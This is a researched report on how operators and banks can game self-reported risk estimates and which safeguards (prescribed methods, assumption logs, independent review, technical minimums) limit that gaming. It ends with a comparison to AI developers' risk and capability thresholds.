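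In **reverse ALARP**, a company uses a cost-benefit calculation to justify removing or omitting a measure that the industry already accepts as good practice. In a 2006 study for the Norwegian regulator, the consultancy Preventor examined how companies handled ALARP. Vinnem of Preventor later summarised the findings, saying that some companies were using such analyses to show that they did not need to introduce accepted practice. He called this "negative ALARP" and warned that it could become more common if the limits disappeared.

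In his summary, he does not say how many companies did this, which measures they left out or whether anyone altered an input. The companies may not have needed to alter inputs. In the example, the measure saves 0.025 lives over 25 years, which is worth £25,000 at £1 million a life. At a cost of £100,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis even with honest inputs. The company gets this result by leaving out the factor for gross disproportion.

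Under HSE's requirement of gross disproportion, a company cannot reject a safety measure just because it costs somewhat more than the gain is worth. Norway forbids using a risk calculation to set aside a specific legal requirement. That rule protects lifeboats and firewater systems, which the law requires, but not good practice that has never become law.

Abrahamsen and colleagues also reject the use of standard cost-benefit analysis to prove gross disproportion, because it gives too little weight to uncertainty and shifts the emphasis from protection to economic growth. They suggest that a company first install any measure that improves safety at a small cost, then any measure that a cost-benefit analysis favours, if such an analysis is meaningful. For the remaining measures, the company considers whether they would reduce uncertainty or make the platform more robust. An unfavourable calculation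 is therefore not enough to reject a measure, which removes much of the reward for reverse ALARP, although the last step still depends on the company's own judgement.

The Norwegian evidence so far gives little reason to expect ALARP alone to do better. Abrahamsen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to a regime without mandatory limits, acknowledge that it has not worked well in practice. They attribute this to a conflict of interest, because companies under ALARP are supposed to favour safety more than many of them think reasonable. Dropping the limits would not remove that conflict.

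### The options for Norway

The regulator commissioned the 2023 report to compare four options for the rules. Aven and colleagues assessed each option qualitatively on matters such as safety, transparency, flexibility and the expertise it would require. The table lists some of their main doubts, along with Vinnem's ranking of the corresponding options from two years earlier.

| Option | Numeric limits in the rules | Some of the doubts in 2023 | Ranking in 2021 |
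|---|---|---|---|
| General requirements | None required, but companies may set their own | Relies most on trust and competence, and outsiders find it harder to see the reasons for a decision | Advised against |
| Intermediate solution | The state sets some, such as 1 in 10,000 a year for main safety functions, and companies need not add any | Mostly falls between the options above and below | Third |
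| Present regime with better methods | Companies set limits and must justify them | May freeze safety at its present level | Second |
| Stricter requirements | The state decides how strict the companies' limits must be, and they tighten over time | May become a game about numbers, and is hard to apply to new technology | First |

For the third option, Vinnem had mainly wanted the regulator to change how it supervised companies, so that they could no longer keep the same limits for more than 20 years. He thought the regulator could do this within a few months, whereas new regulations would take several years.

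Aven and colleagues found that no option was clearly best, and they did not rank them. They noted that this could be a reason to keep the present regime, because large changes cost money and carry their own risks. The choice depends on how people weigh each consideration, and above all on whether they trust companies to want good safety. They also write that more trust makes a system easier to exploit, and that limits can serve as one of the controls.

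They acknowledge that their assessment isn't neutral between the two camps, because it assumes that a calculated number captures only part of the risk. They say stricter limits would have scored better if they had assumed instead that risk is an objective quantity that analysts can estimate precisely. Three of the four authors had also worked on the 2020 report.

Haugen preferred to adjust the present regime, and he suggested a variant that would remove some of the temptation by setting the criterion at the industry's current level of risk. A company could exceed it, but only with good arguments, based on a broad assessment, that it could not meet it. A result slightly above the criterion would then lead to a discussion instead of a failure, so a company would gain less by adjusting its analysis to lower the result. The criterion would also become stricter as the industry improved. However,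 if the regulator derived it from the companies' calculations, selective adjustment across the industry would lower the apparent level of risk without making anyone safer.

The 2020 report proposed a similar idea, a qualitative criterion requiring a company to argue that its risk is no higher than the level established in the industry today. Aven and colleagues write that an industry project to simplify risk analysis has adopted this thinking, and that they expected it to appear in the next edition of NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian standard for risk analysis. Companies may therefore come to rely less on numeric limits even if the regulations stay the same.

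Havtil says the 2023 report is part of the basis for its further work on acceptance criteria, including how it words the requirements. Its summary lists the four options without choosing one. Section 9 of the Management Regulations still requires operators to set their own criteria.

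## What do bank risk models show about self-reported risk?

Large banks calculate their own risk, and regulators use the result to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. It is expensive, so banks have a reason to report low risk, much as offshore operators do. But banks lose money often enough for outsiders to check afterwards whether an estimate was too low, while major offshore accidents are far too rare for such a check.

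The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international standards, and national authorities write them into law. Under these rules, a bank may use its own risk models for both its trading and its loans once its supervisor has approved them.

### How losses expose a low estimate

Banks report a value-at-risk (VaR) for their trading. A one-day VaR of £10 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than £10 million on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days when the loss exceeded the VaR, called exceptions. A bank with four or fewer exceptions in the past year is in the Green zone and must hold three times its ten-day VaR in capital. With five to nine, it is in the Yellow zone, where the multiplier rises and the bank has to prove that its model is sound. With ten or more, it is in the Red zone, where the multiplier is four and the supervisor can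 stop the bank from using its own model.

Such a count can help detect a bank that understates its VaR. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and it reports only 80% of its true VaR. Its losses then exceed the reported figure on about 3.1% of days instead of 1%. Over 250 trading days, it would average 7.8 exceptions and have about a 90% chance of five or more. A bank that reports its true VaR would average 2.5 exceptions and have an 11% chance of five or more.

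A regulator would have to watch 250 platforms for ten years to collect the same amount of evidence about temporary refuges. If each platform had a TRIF of 1 in 1,000 a year, the regulator would expect 2.5 refuge failures. If the true TRIFs were twice as high, it would expect five, but would have only a 56% chance of seeing five or more. It would also be testing the industry as a whole, and would learn almost nothing about any one company.

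Market returns do not follow a normal distribution. Prices sometimes become much more volatile within weeks, and even models built in good faith then underestimate risk at many banks at once. A high count of losses larger than a bank's risk estimate shows that the estimate was too low, but not why. To look for intent, researchers compare banks that had a strong reason to understate their risk with banks that had a weaker one.

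### Trading losses at banks short of capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) makes this comparison using 497 quarterly observations of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter over the whole period, close to the 0.63 expected from a correct model. But the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, during the financial crisis.

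Reporting a low VaR benefits a bank more when it is short of capital, because raising new capital is then especially costly. The researchers compared each bank with its own average and controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank began a quarter with one standard deviation less equity capital, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by roughly 20%. Riskier trading does not explain the result, since it should raise the reported VaR and leave the exceptions at one day in 100.

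Honest error could still explain why banks with less capital have more exceptions. A bank with a bad model might lose money in the crisis, start the next quarter with less capital, and have more exceptions because the model is still bad. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing banks near the boundary between the Green and Yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay Green if it reports honestly. A bank with four can expect to turn Yellow anyway, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. The two banks' models are probably about equally good. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, those on the Green side averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, while those on the Yellow side averaged 2.48. A shortage of capital also made more difference on the Yellow side.

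This test is clever, but only 24 of the observations were in the Yellow group. A bank with seven recent exceptions may also have a worse model than one with two. The other results fit the incentive too. The link between lower capital and more exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price. It was strongest in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when having one standard deviation less capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, though that is also when an unmanipulated model was most likely to fail.

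### The same borrower under two sets of rules

Loans allow a cleaner comparison, because two banks that lend to the same firm both have to estimate the probability that the firm defaults within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records from Germany's central bank for 2008–2012, after the country introduced the Basel II rules in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use their own models.

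Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time over several years. During the changeover, a bank's estimate of default probability determined the capital requirement for some of its loans, while the older standard rules still determined it for others. The bank reported a default probability for both groups.

Banks reported a default probability 22% to 29% lower for the same firm in the same year when the estimate affected their capital requirement. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks. Correcting the difference would raise the required capital for the median loan from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

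Banks' default estimates were too low where they set the capital requirement. These estimates averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. For the other loans, the estimates averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted each year. An unexpected recession is an unlikely explanation, because it should have made both groups of estimates too low. Poor modelling is also unlikely, because the approved models were slightly better at telling which borrowers would default, even though they put the overall default rate too low.

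Interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew their lower default estimates understated the risk. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans with the lower estimates and 7.9% on the others, and the gap persisted when the researchers compared loans to the same firm. The researchers could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample, but default estimates in that part showed the same patterns as in the full sample.

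Even so, the banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. The problem lay mostly in new loans. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults on loans issued in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than on loans issued in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out bad news that does not appear in a firm's accounts. This is close to selective adjustment offshore, because every input in the file can be true. They write that their paper is "not about explicit manipulation, outright fraud".

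They also consider an innocent explanation. A firm tends to borrow from whichever bank rates it most favourably, so the risk estimates on new loans will be too low even if no bank intends it. They accept that this may have happened, but the interest rates are hard to reconcile with it, because a bank that honestly underestimated a borrower's risk would be expected to charge that borrower a lower rate.

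Supervisors had approved all the models and required the banks to validate them every year. The supervisors missed the pattern partly because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults, and did not see the interest rates. The researchers could see it because they had all the banks' loans in one dataset.

### Several banks rating one loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loans, without using data on actual defaults. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, in an American supervisory database. Their data included estimates from 15 banks for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimated probability of default was from the median estimate of the banks reporting on it.

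Some banks' risk estimates were consistently low and others' consistently high, with one bank averaging 25% below the median and another 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. For each percentage point by which a bank's Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) was lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower.

The gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached about one percentage point across whole portfolios. For a typical loan, reducing the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the required capital by about a sixth.

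Incompetence would make a bank's estimates inaccurate, but there is no obvious reason it would make them low. Banks with little capital might just be more optimistic, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself, and found that its estimates tended to be lower when it had less capital. The effect was larger for private companies, about which there is less public information that could contradict a bank's estimates. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks left out information they used to set those rates. The later published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reached the same main conclusions.

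Their method cannot show whether any bank estimated the risk correctly. If all the banks in a syndicate understated the risk equally, none would differ from the median, and the method would not detect the understatement.

The German and American studies disagree about whether banks understate risk more for safe or risky borrowers. Both use the regulatory formula in which required capital rises quickly with default probability for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues reason that banks gain most by lowering the estimates for safe borrowers, and find the worst understatement there. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Plosser and Santos reason that a bank must lower its estimate more for a risky borrower to save the same capital, and find the effect of low capital strongest among risky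 borrowers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units, because Plosser and Santos measured gaps in percentage points, which are naturally wider for risky borrowers. But if the same formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of intent. Sorting loans by the reported estimate also exaggerates the German result, since the lowest group includes many loans whose estimates were too low by honest mistake. This matters for the German study's estimate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates, because about €24 billion of that came from the lowest group.

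### What regulators did about it

Regulators have since reduced how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The best-known measure is the output floor in the final Basel III rules, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets with both the standard rules and its own models, and the total it uses may not fall below 72.5% of the standard result.

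Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard rules and £60 billion under its own models. With a capital requirement of 8%, it would need £4.8 billion of capital under its own models. The floor raises this to £5.8 billion, and the bank can no longer reduce its required capital by lowering its estimates further.

The floor was only partly in force in 2026. The EU set it at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the example would still hold £4.8 billion and could gain by reporting less risk. Britain had postponed its version to January 2027.

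The drawback of a floor is that, once it binds, a bank can replace safe borrowers with risky ones in the same standard category without needing more capital. Regulators originally introduced models to prevent this.

Some rules go further and remove the models. *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, described the end of internal models for operational risk capital, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. The EU's date for ending their use was January 2025. For loans, the new EU rules let banks be selective about where they use models. According to the ECB (2025), banks can apply until 10 July 2027, under a transitional arrangement, to stop using models for whole classes of loans.

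The ordinary VaR that Begley and colleagues studied now matters less in trading, because reforms after the crisis added further capital charges, including one based on VaR in stressed markets. *The VAR-centric models that never were*, another Risk.net analysis, found that this charge alone was seldom less than half of the total from banks' trading models.

Not everyone thinks standard rules measure risk better. *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, a Risk.net opinion piece, points out that the standard method for trading relies on price movements from the 2008 crash, which become less relevant with time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), however, conclude in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* that simpler regulation combined with strong capital standards would make the financial system more stable. In their German study, they had doubted that models supplied by supervisors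 would help much, because banks would adapt their behaviour to those too.

### How far the comparison carries offshore

A capital requirement rises continuously with the estimated risk, so a bank gains from every reduction in the estimate. This makes the bank studies more relevant to Norwegian explosion loads than to pass/fail limits such as those on FAR. The studies do not measure how analysts respond to a result just above such a limit, and nobody has published the offshore results that would show this.

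Banks also profit more directly from a lower risk estimate, which frees capital at once with no change to the business. An offshore operator saves money only if the lower estimate lets it leave out a wall or avoid moving a refuge. Engineers may also be more reluctant to understate fire risk than bankers are to understate default risk, because people could die in a fire, though none of the three studies can test this.

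German banks understated defaults in every year from 2008 to 2012, even though banks have frequent losses that may soon expose a low estimate, which should make them more honest. An offshore operator is much less likely to be exposed, because its platform will probably never have the accident that would contradict its analysis.

The American method would still work offshore, because it doesn't depend on accidents having happened. A regulator could hire several consultancies, rather than one second team, to repeat an operator's analysis, and then compare the operator's result with their median. The regulator would have to choose the consultancies itself, because otherwise they might all share the operators' incentive and err in the same direction.

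Outcomes can also test the early steps of a QRA. Suppose the analyses for all Norwegian platforms together predict four serious leaks a year when the true rate is eight. After five years the regulator would have counted about 40 leaks against a predicted 20, a gap far too large to be chance. Ignited leaks are much rarer, and refuge failures rarer still, so the later steps are harder to test this way. An analyst who knew someone was checking the leak frequency could lower the probability of escalation instead.

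## Which safeguards make a numeric limit harder to manipulate?

In Flanders, a few companies became eligible for a permit by having a second expert repeat their risk calculation. Flemish plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances need a QRA by a recognised outside expert, and the calculated risk to the surroundings must meet fixed criteria. Imbrechts (2019), who works for the Flemish government, reports in *New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* that the first calculation put these companies' risk above the criteria and the second put it much lower. She doesn't give the companies' reasons, so some may have genuinely doubted the first result, but a company could use the same approach to pick the most favourable of several analyses.

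The Flemish government then asked four experts, each with different software, to analyse the same fictitious installations. They first worked in their usual way, then agreed on common assumptions and calculated again. The table gives the distance at which the yearly risk of death falls to 1 in a million.

| Installation | Range of the four results, usual methods | Range after agreement |
|---|---|---|
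| Warehouse fire | 88 to 532 m | 200 to 333 m |
| Pentane tank | 56 to 416 m | 56 to 195 m |
| Butadiene tank | 30 to 140 m | 32 to 55 m |

This is good evidence that common assumptions reduce the differences between analysts. The results for the butadiene tank may understate this effect, because the experts had adopted the assumptions agreed for the pentane tank before their first calculation.

However, the warehouse figures after agreement hold only if the heat of the fire does not lift the smoke. Three of the four experts had originally ignored this effect. When all four included it, the distances became much shorter and the calculated risk of an accident killing many people disappeared. A single modelling choice left open to the experts can therefore decide whether a company gets its permit. Flanders made a common manual compulsory for new permit applications in August 2017, but experts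 can still choose their software.

### One compulsory program

The Netherlands went further and prescribed the software as well. Dutch law forbids houses and schools where the calculated risk of death from a hazardous plant exceeds 1 in a million a year, so a small change in the result can be expensive for a company or a landowner. Before the software was prescribed, RIVM, the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, had compared five sets of calculation tools on one invented plant. All the participants deviated from the guidelines they were supposed to share, some because of their software and others for practical reasons or on principle.

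Because the results differed significantly, the government chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006. It made the program compulsory in 2008, along with a manual that fixes the accident scenarios and failure frequencies. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) report in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* that calculations became substantially more uniform and that authorities and companies argued less about them. The researchers don't measure the improvement, and they work at RIVM, which manages the program.

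Different methods sometimes agree. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) found that the British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods gave similar results for a fictitious gas plant, although they work very differently. But these were national methods, which probably leave an analyst less choice than a consultant's own method does.

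A Dutch company may use another model only if it shows that the model is relevant to the decision, better validated for the case, well documented and available to other users. In the first five years, the authorities recorded two such requests. They rejected one immediately for lack of information. The other was for a fire model that predicted shorter flames and a smaller danger zone. That model passed the scientific review on condition that other companies could use it too.

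One drawback of the rigid method is that it is slow to update because it is part of the law. By 2013, the Dutch version lagged behind the international one. Before a later update, RIVM's *Consequence study SAFETI-NL 8* examined its effect on 149 situations. SAFETI-NL is still used for permits and planning, and RIVM introduced a new version in January 2025.

A compulsory program also attracts inexperienced users. To get a licence, an organisation had to send one employee on a four-day course. About 190 organisations had a licence by 2010, but the country produced only about 250 analyses a year. Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that the quality of the analyses varied greatly.

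Fixed failure frequencies also give companies little credit for preventing accidents. A plant with excellent maintenance gets the same frequency as one with mediocre maintenance. Its analyst cannot manipulate that input, but the result is also a poorer measure of how safe the plant is.

The fixed values may be wrong. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation from the Dutch Hazardous Substances Council, traced the burst frequency for pressure vessels back to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. A later Dutch study had divided that frequency by at least ten without a thorough justification. For a stationary tank of liquefied gas that bursts and explodes, the British regulator used a frequency 40 to 140 times higher than the Dutch one.

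Such errors matter because the danger zone is very sensitive to the inputs. At a filling station for liquefied petroleum gas, raising the probability of an explosion during unloading by 50% increases the zone's radius from 50 to 100 metres. This sensitivity doesn't show when the inputs are fixed, so van Xanten and colleagues call the method's robustness artificially high. They also found that the Dutch formula for deaths from heat is more pessimistic than the British one, which makes the risk look higher.

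Prescribing a method moves discretion from the analyst to whoever writes the manual. Companies can then no longer adjust the prescribed inputs for a single plant that fails the limit, which rules out most selective adjustment. But a mistake in the manual affects every plant at once, and officials have their own reasons not to correct it. The Dutch manual, for example, kept an ignition rule that van Xanten and colleagues consider physically wrong, to keep results close to earlier ones.

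### What the Norwegian standard now fixes

*NORSOK Z-013:2024* (Sandøy, 2024) presented Norway's revised standard for risk analysis in March 2024. The standard combines normative annexes, which analysts must follow to comply, with informative annexes, which offer guidance.

| Annex | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normative | Assessing the loss of main safety functions |
| B | Normative | How long a leak lasts, how the gas spreads and whether it ignites |
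| C | Informative | How critical each assumption is |
| D | Normative | Which exposures kill, and how to count the deaths |
| E | Informative | Recognised data sources |
| F | Informative | Probabilistic explosion analysis |

The normative annexes cover several of the inputs an analyst could most easily adjust. Annex A now defines the fire and explosion loads that destroy a main safety function, so it is harder for a company to argue that a damaged escape route still counts as usable. Annex D does the same for deaths. Annex B limits the choice of ignition model.

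The previous edition had an annex on explosion analysis that settled the method but left out important details. Companies followed it for years, but the results "did not seem to converge", according to RISP (2019), a project on simpler risk analysis sponsored by seven oil companies. Each large consultancy had built its own program on the annex, with different approaches to leaks, ignition and the spread of gas. Nobody had organised a comparison of these programs since 2001. RISP gives no figures for the differences, but the consultancies that wrote this part of its report were describing their own work.

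The 2024 edition makes the methods for ignition and gas dispersion normative, which should remove some of these differences. But the explosion analysis and the data sources are still informative, which leaves much of the temptation to lower the explosion loads. Analysts can also use methods outside the standard if they justify them, and Sandøy described the freedom to choose the level of detail as great.

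The Norwegian regulator wanted the revision partly to stop companies from using analysis to escape a design load. *Revidert NORSOK Z-013* ("Revised NORSOK Z-013"), Heide's (2024) presentation for Havtil at the same launch, lists this among the regulator's expectations from 2020. It also asks companies not to search the new standard for loopholes that would let them accept poorer solutions. This is as close as the Norwegian regulator has come to acknowledging manipulation, but Heide gave no examples. The regulations don't require companies to use the standard, but they do require them to achieve at least its level. Neither presentation reports any effect on results, because the standard was only just being launched.

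### Replacing the calculation with fixed solutions

RISP's main proposal was to stop calculating the total risk of familiar designs. Specialists first check the hazards in each area of the platform for anything unusual. If an area falls within the "validity envelope", the conditions under which past experience applies, the engineers use a ready-made requirement. For example, the structure must withstand a head-on collision at 4 metres per second with the largest supply vessel that approaches it. The company no longer has to calculate whether the platform meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for main safety functions. RISP assumes that it does because similar platforms did.

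RISP's rule for risers removes the temptation to adjust the leak frequency. In the earlier example, a 5% cut in that frequency saved a company from fireproofing its seven risers. Under RISP's rule, the platform must withstand a fire from any riser whenever the fire frequency is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, so the company would gain nothing from the cut.

But somebody still has to calculate the fixed values. Under RISP's rule for process fires, escape routes and muster areas must survive a fire fed by 30 kilograms of oil or gas per second. RISP estimated that larger fires start in a large process module 0.7 times in 10,000 years. If the true frequency is 50% higher, it exceeds the limit of once in 10,000 years in every such module, and a company that no longer calculates the frequency would not notice.

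Outsiders should therefore be able to check the values, which RISP admitted was not yet fully possible. The project had only partly documented the basis of its models, and it had not recorded disagreements among experts or settled how to keep the models up to date. It had also not yet precisely described the validity envelope or finished its explosion model.

An imprecise envelope gives companies a new opportunity for manipulation, because they can present a novel design as familiar or a familiar one as novel. RISP expected many projects to challenge the fixed requirements to save money, and possibly to turn to other methods of analysis. A company that is allowed to compare the fixed requirement with its own calculation will tend to choose the cheaper one. The regulator could prevent this by making the company commit to one before seeing both results.

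Vinnem objects instead that RISP builds on the idea that whatever has proved good enough is good enough, whereas traditional analyses usually end with suggestions for reducing the risk further. RISP's leaders told him that risk reduction got no less attention under their method, but conceded to some extent that it got too little in traditional analyses. RISP did aim for at least the present level of safety, so his objection is fair if that level also becomes the goal. But a fixed solution can hold back improvement and still be hard to manipulate.

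### Matching the criterion to the knowledge

Abrahamsen and colleagues wanted the type of criterion to depend on how much people know. Gerhard Ersdal of the Norwegian regulator turned this into a practical test. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, he explains that knowledge is strong if different teams would get the same result without any restrictions on method and data.

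| Knowledge | What different teams would find | Typical case | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The same result, with no restrictions | A well-known type of platform in a well-known area | Good practice such as RISP, or a numeric limit |
| Medium | The same result only if somebody restricts the method and data | New areas, or new concepts such as autonomous vessels | A qualitative criterion, possibly a numeric limit |
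| Weak | Only insight into the risks and a way to compare alternatives | Prototypes with little data | Caution, with a focus on robustness and resilience |

The test is useful against manipulation because it measures how much freedom the analyst has. If unrestricted teams agree, no reasonable choice of inputs can change the result much. If they agree only under restrictions, a numeric limit must come with a prescribed method. If knowledge is weak, a company can defend almost any number, so a limit would offer little protection.

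Familiar technology may not pass the test. Storage tanks are familiar, but the longest of the four Flemish distances for the pentane tank was seven times the shortest. Explosion analyses for Norwegian platforms also disagreed, even though the consultancies followed the same standard. Much of what the industry regards as well known may therefore belong in Ersdal's middle category.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the result is right. Dutch analysts who use the same failure frequency for a pressure vessel will agree even if that frequency is ten times too low. In practice, somebody also has to classify each project, and a company that wants to use a numeric limit will argue that its knowledge is strong.

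### Margins for uncertainty

A regulator can also require the estimated risk to be well below the limit. In the earlier example, the platform's true risk is twice the limit. If the estimate has to be below half the limit, the platform's chance of passing falls from 24% to 8% with a single analysis, and from 75% to 35% with the lowest of five independent ones.

The margin makes an honest analysis of a safe platform less likely to pass. If the platform's true risk is 40% of the limit, the analysis passes 82% of the time under the ordinary rule but only 59% with the margin. If it doesn't pass, the operator may have to pay for protection that the platform does not need.

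A fixed margin in effect lowers the limit, and an analyst can adjust the inputs to meet the lower one too. It mainly protects against luck and small adjustments. A margin that the analyst chooses is weaker still. In explosion studies, according to RISP, analysts add a contingency to inputs such as the leak frequency, and often to the final load, because the drawings are still incomplete. If they set the contingency after seeing the load, it becomes another input they can adjust to meet the limit.

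One safeguard is to build the safety margin into the prescribed data, so that individual analysts can't influence its size. For example, when RIVM derives new failure frequencies, it uses the upper 95% confidence limit where possible instead of the middle estimate.

### Fixing the assumptions before the result is known

Prescribed methods never cover every assumption, so an analyst can still revise the rest selectively. A log could make this visible. Before running the model, the team would record each assumption, its source and the range it considers reasonable. It would enter every later change with the date, the reason and the results before and after. An inspector could then see the order in which the analyst tried the inputs.

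A log does not by itself deal with the assumptions that nobody revisits, and neither does HSE's rule on justifying changes to a TRIF. The log needs an additional rule that a team reopening one assumption after a bad result must re-examine all the critical ones. The analyst in the earlier example, who stopped after three helpful corrections, would then also have to examine the five that would raise the result.

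Annex C of NORSOK Z-013 would help make a numeric limit harder to manipulate because it contains a method for judging which assumptions are critical. The standard also requires companies to document their assumptions. Documentation alone doesn't show whether the analyst chose an assumption before or after seeing the result, so the documents also need to record the date of each choice.

A related RISP rule is that the project should not reopen a recommendation from its models unless the basis for it has changed. This would end many of the repeated analyses that Fløttum complained about, but it would also leave an honest mistake in the models uncorrected until the next platform.

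A log takes time to keep, and it has to allow for changes because engineers keep moving equipment during design. An analyst can also defeat it by making a few trial runs before filling it in. Software that automatically saved every run would make this harder, unless the analyst did the trial runs on another computer.

### Independent review

In the Netherlands, the local authority must approve the QRA before permitting the activity. The company submits its input files with the report, so an inspector with the same program can repeat the calculation. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that the data in the report sometimes differ from those in the files, often because of copying errors. They don't say how often this happened or whether it ever changed a decision.

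Such a check can catch falsification and mistakes, but it works less well against selective adjustment, because the program will reproduce a favourable result from favourable inputs. The inspector also has to know enough to question the inputs. Many Dutch authorities lacked the experience to do this, and in 2013 they decided to pool their specialists in a few expert groups. Norway would need a bigger change, since the 2013 expert group found no provision there for explicit approval of risk analyses.

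A completely new analysis is a stronger check if the regulator commissions it. The Flemish companies obtained a second analysis, but they decided when to ask for one and could submit the more favourable result. With the usual methods, a company that could choose among the four Flemish experts would report a distance of 88 metres for the warehouse, whereas the median is 304 metres. For the pentane tank, the lowest result is 56 metres and the median is 91. A regulator that used the median would remove the advantage of finding one lenient expert, but somebody would have to pay for four analyses.

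### Requirements that no calculation can waive

A technical minimum avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on a calculated risk. Norway, for example, requires free-fall lifeboats, which drop into the sea from a ramp. A company cannot remove a boat by showing that people are unlikely to need it, and an inspector can check compliance by counting the seats.

Vinnem writes that no other country with risk-based regulations has such minimums. They cover stability after damage as well as lifeboats and firewater systems. He believes that they, together with the rules on main safety functions, counteract what the companies' generous risk limits might otherwise allow. This is plausible because a platform must meet these requirements however easily it meets its FAR limit, but he does not compare platforms with and without them.

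Technical minimums have the drawback that a company must pay for the equipment even where it adds little safety. On an unmanned platform, for example, the money for a lifeboat may be better spent on something else. The minimums also cover only the dangers the regulator thought of, and new designs may bring others.

Some minimums also leave room for interpretation. Norwegian platforms must withstand the worst credible process fire, which requires a judgment about which fires are credible. The 2024 standard adds a method for making that judgment. RISP's typical values for the main structure in a naturally ventilated module range from 5 to 30 kilograms of fuel per second, so a company that can argue for the lower end would design for a fire one sixth the size of one at the upper end.

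## Do numeric risk thresholds for AI face the same pressure?

Developers of advanced AI rarely state how much risk they will accept, so they have few numeric risk limits to manipulate. Their safety policies mostly list abilities that a model may not have without extra safeguards. One of the few numbers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns the speed of research. Anthropic plans to have stronger safeguards in place by the time AI doubles its pace of progress. In November 2026, it estimated that the pace was 1.88 times the earlier one.

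### Probability of harm or ability to cause it

A **risk threshold** is a stated maximum probability or amount of harm from an AI system. For example, a company could promise not to release a model that raises the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000.

Suppose two groups a year attempt such an attack, and the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. The yearly probability then rises by about 2 × 0.0005, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Another analyst might assume one attempt every two years and an increase of 0.02 percentage points, which gives 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000, and the model passes. Both analysts could defend their figures, because nobody has records of AI-assisted attacks comparable to the decades of leak data that offshore analysts can use.

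A **capability threshold** is a stated ability that triggers extra safeguards. Developers use it as a stand-in for risk because testing what a model does is much easier than estimating how many people it will harm. Anthropic has one such threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It released the model with expanded biological safeguards.

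### An early warning about low estimates

When Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in 2024, developers did not appear to have any risk thresholds. The paper describes how thresholds could both limit and encourage manipulation. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to argue that the risk is acceptable, whatever the estimate. Having to fix the threshold in advance prevents this, but gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. The researchers expected companies to be able to get the result they want by exploiting the uncertainty and subjectivity of the estimation process.

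This claim matches the offshore critics' charge almost word for word. It was a prediction, because there were no AI risk thresholds whose effects anyone could observe.

Koessler and colleagues still saw advantages in risk thresholds. A company can express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget consistently across them. A regulator can limit the harm without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date. Their main objection was that risk estimates are too unreliable. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious groups.

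They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. It would then test its models for that capability.

This weakens the incentive to underestimate risk but does not remove it, as the researchers acknowledged. A low estimate at the modelling stage leads to a more generous capability threshold, which applies to every later model until somebody revises it. But the company has to make that estimate before it knows which model would exceed a stricter threshold.

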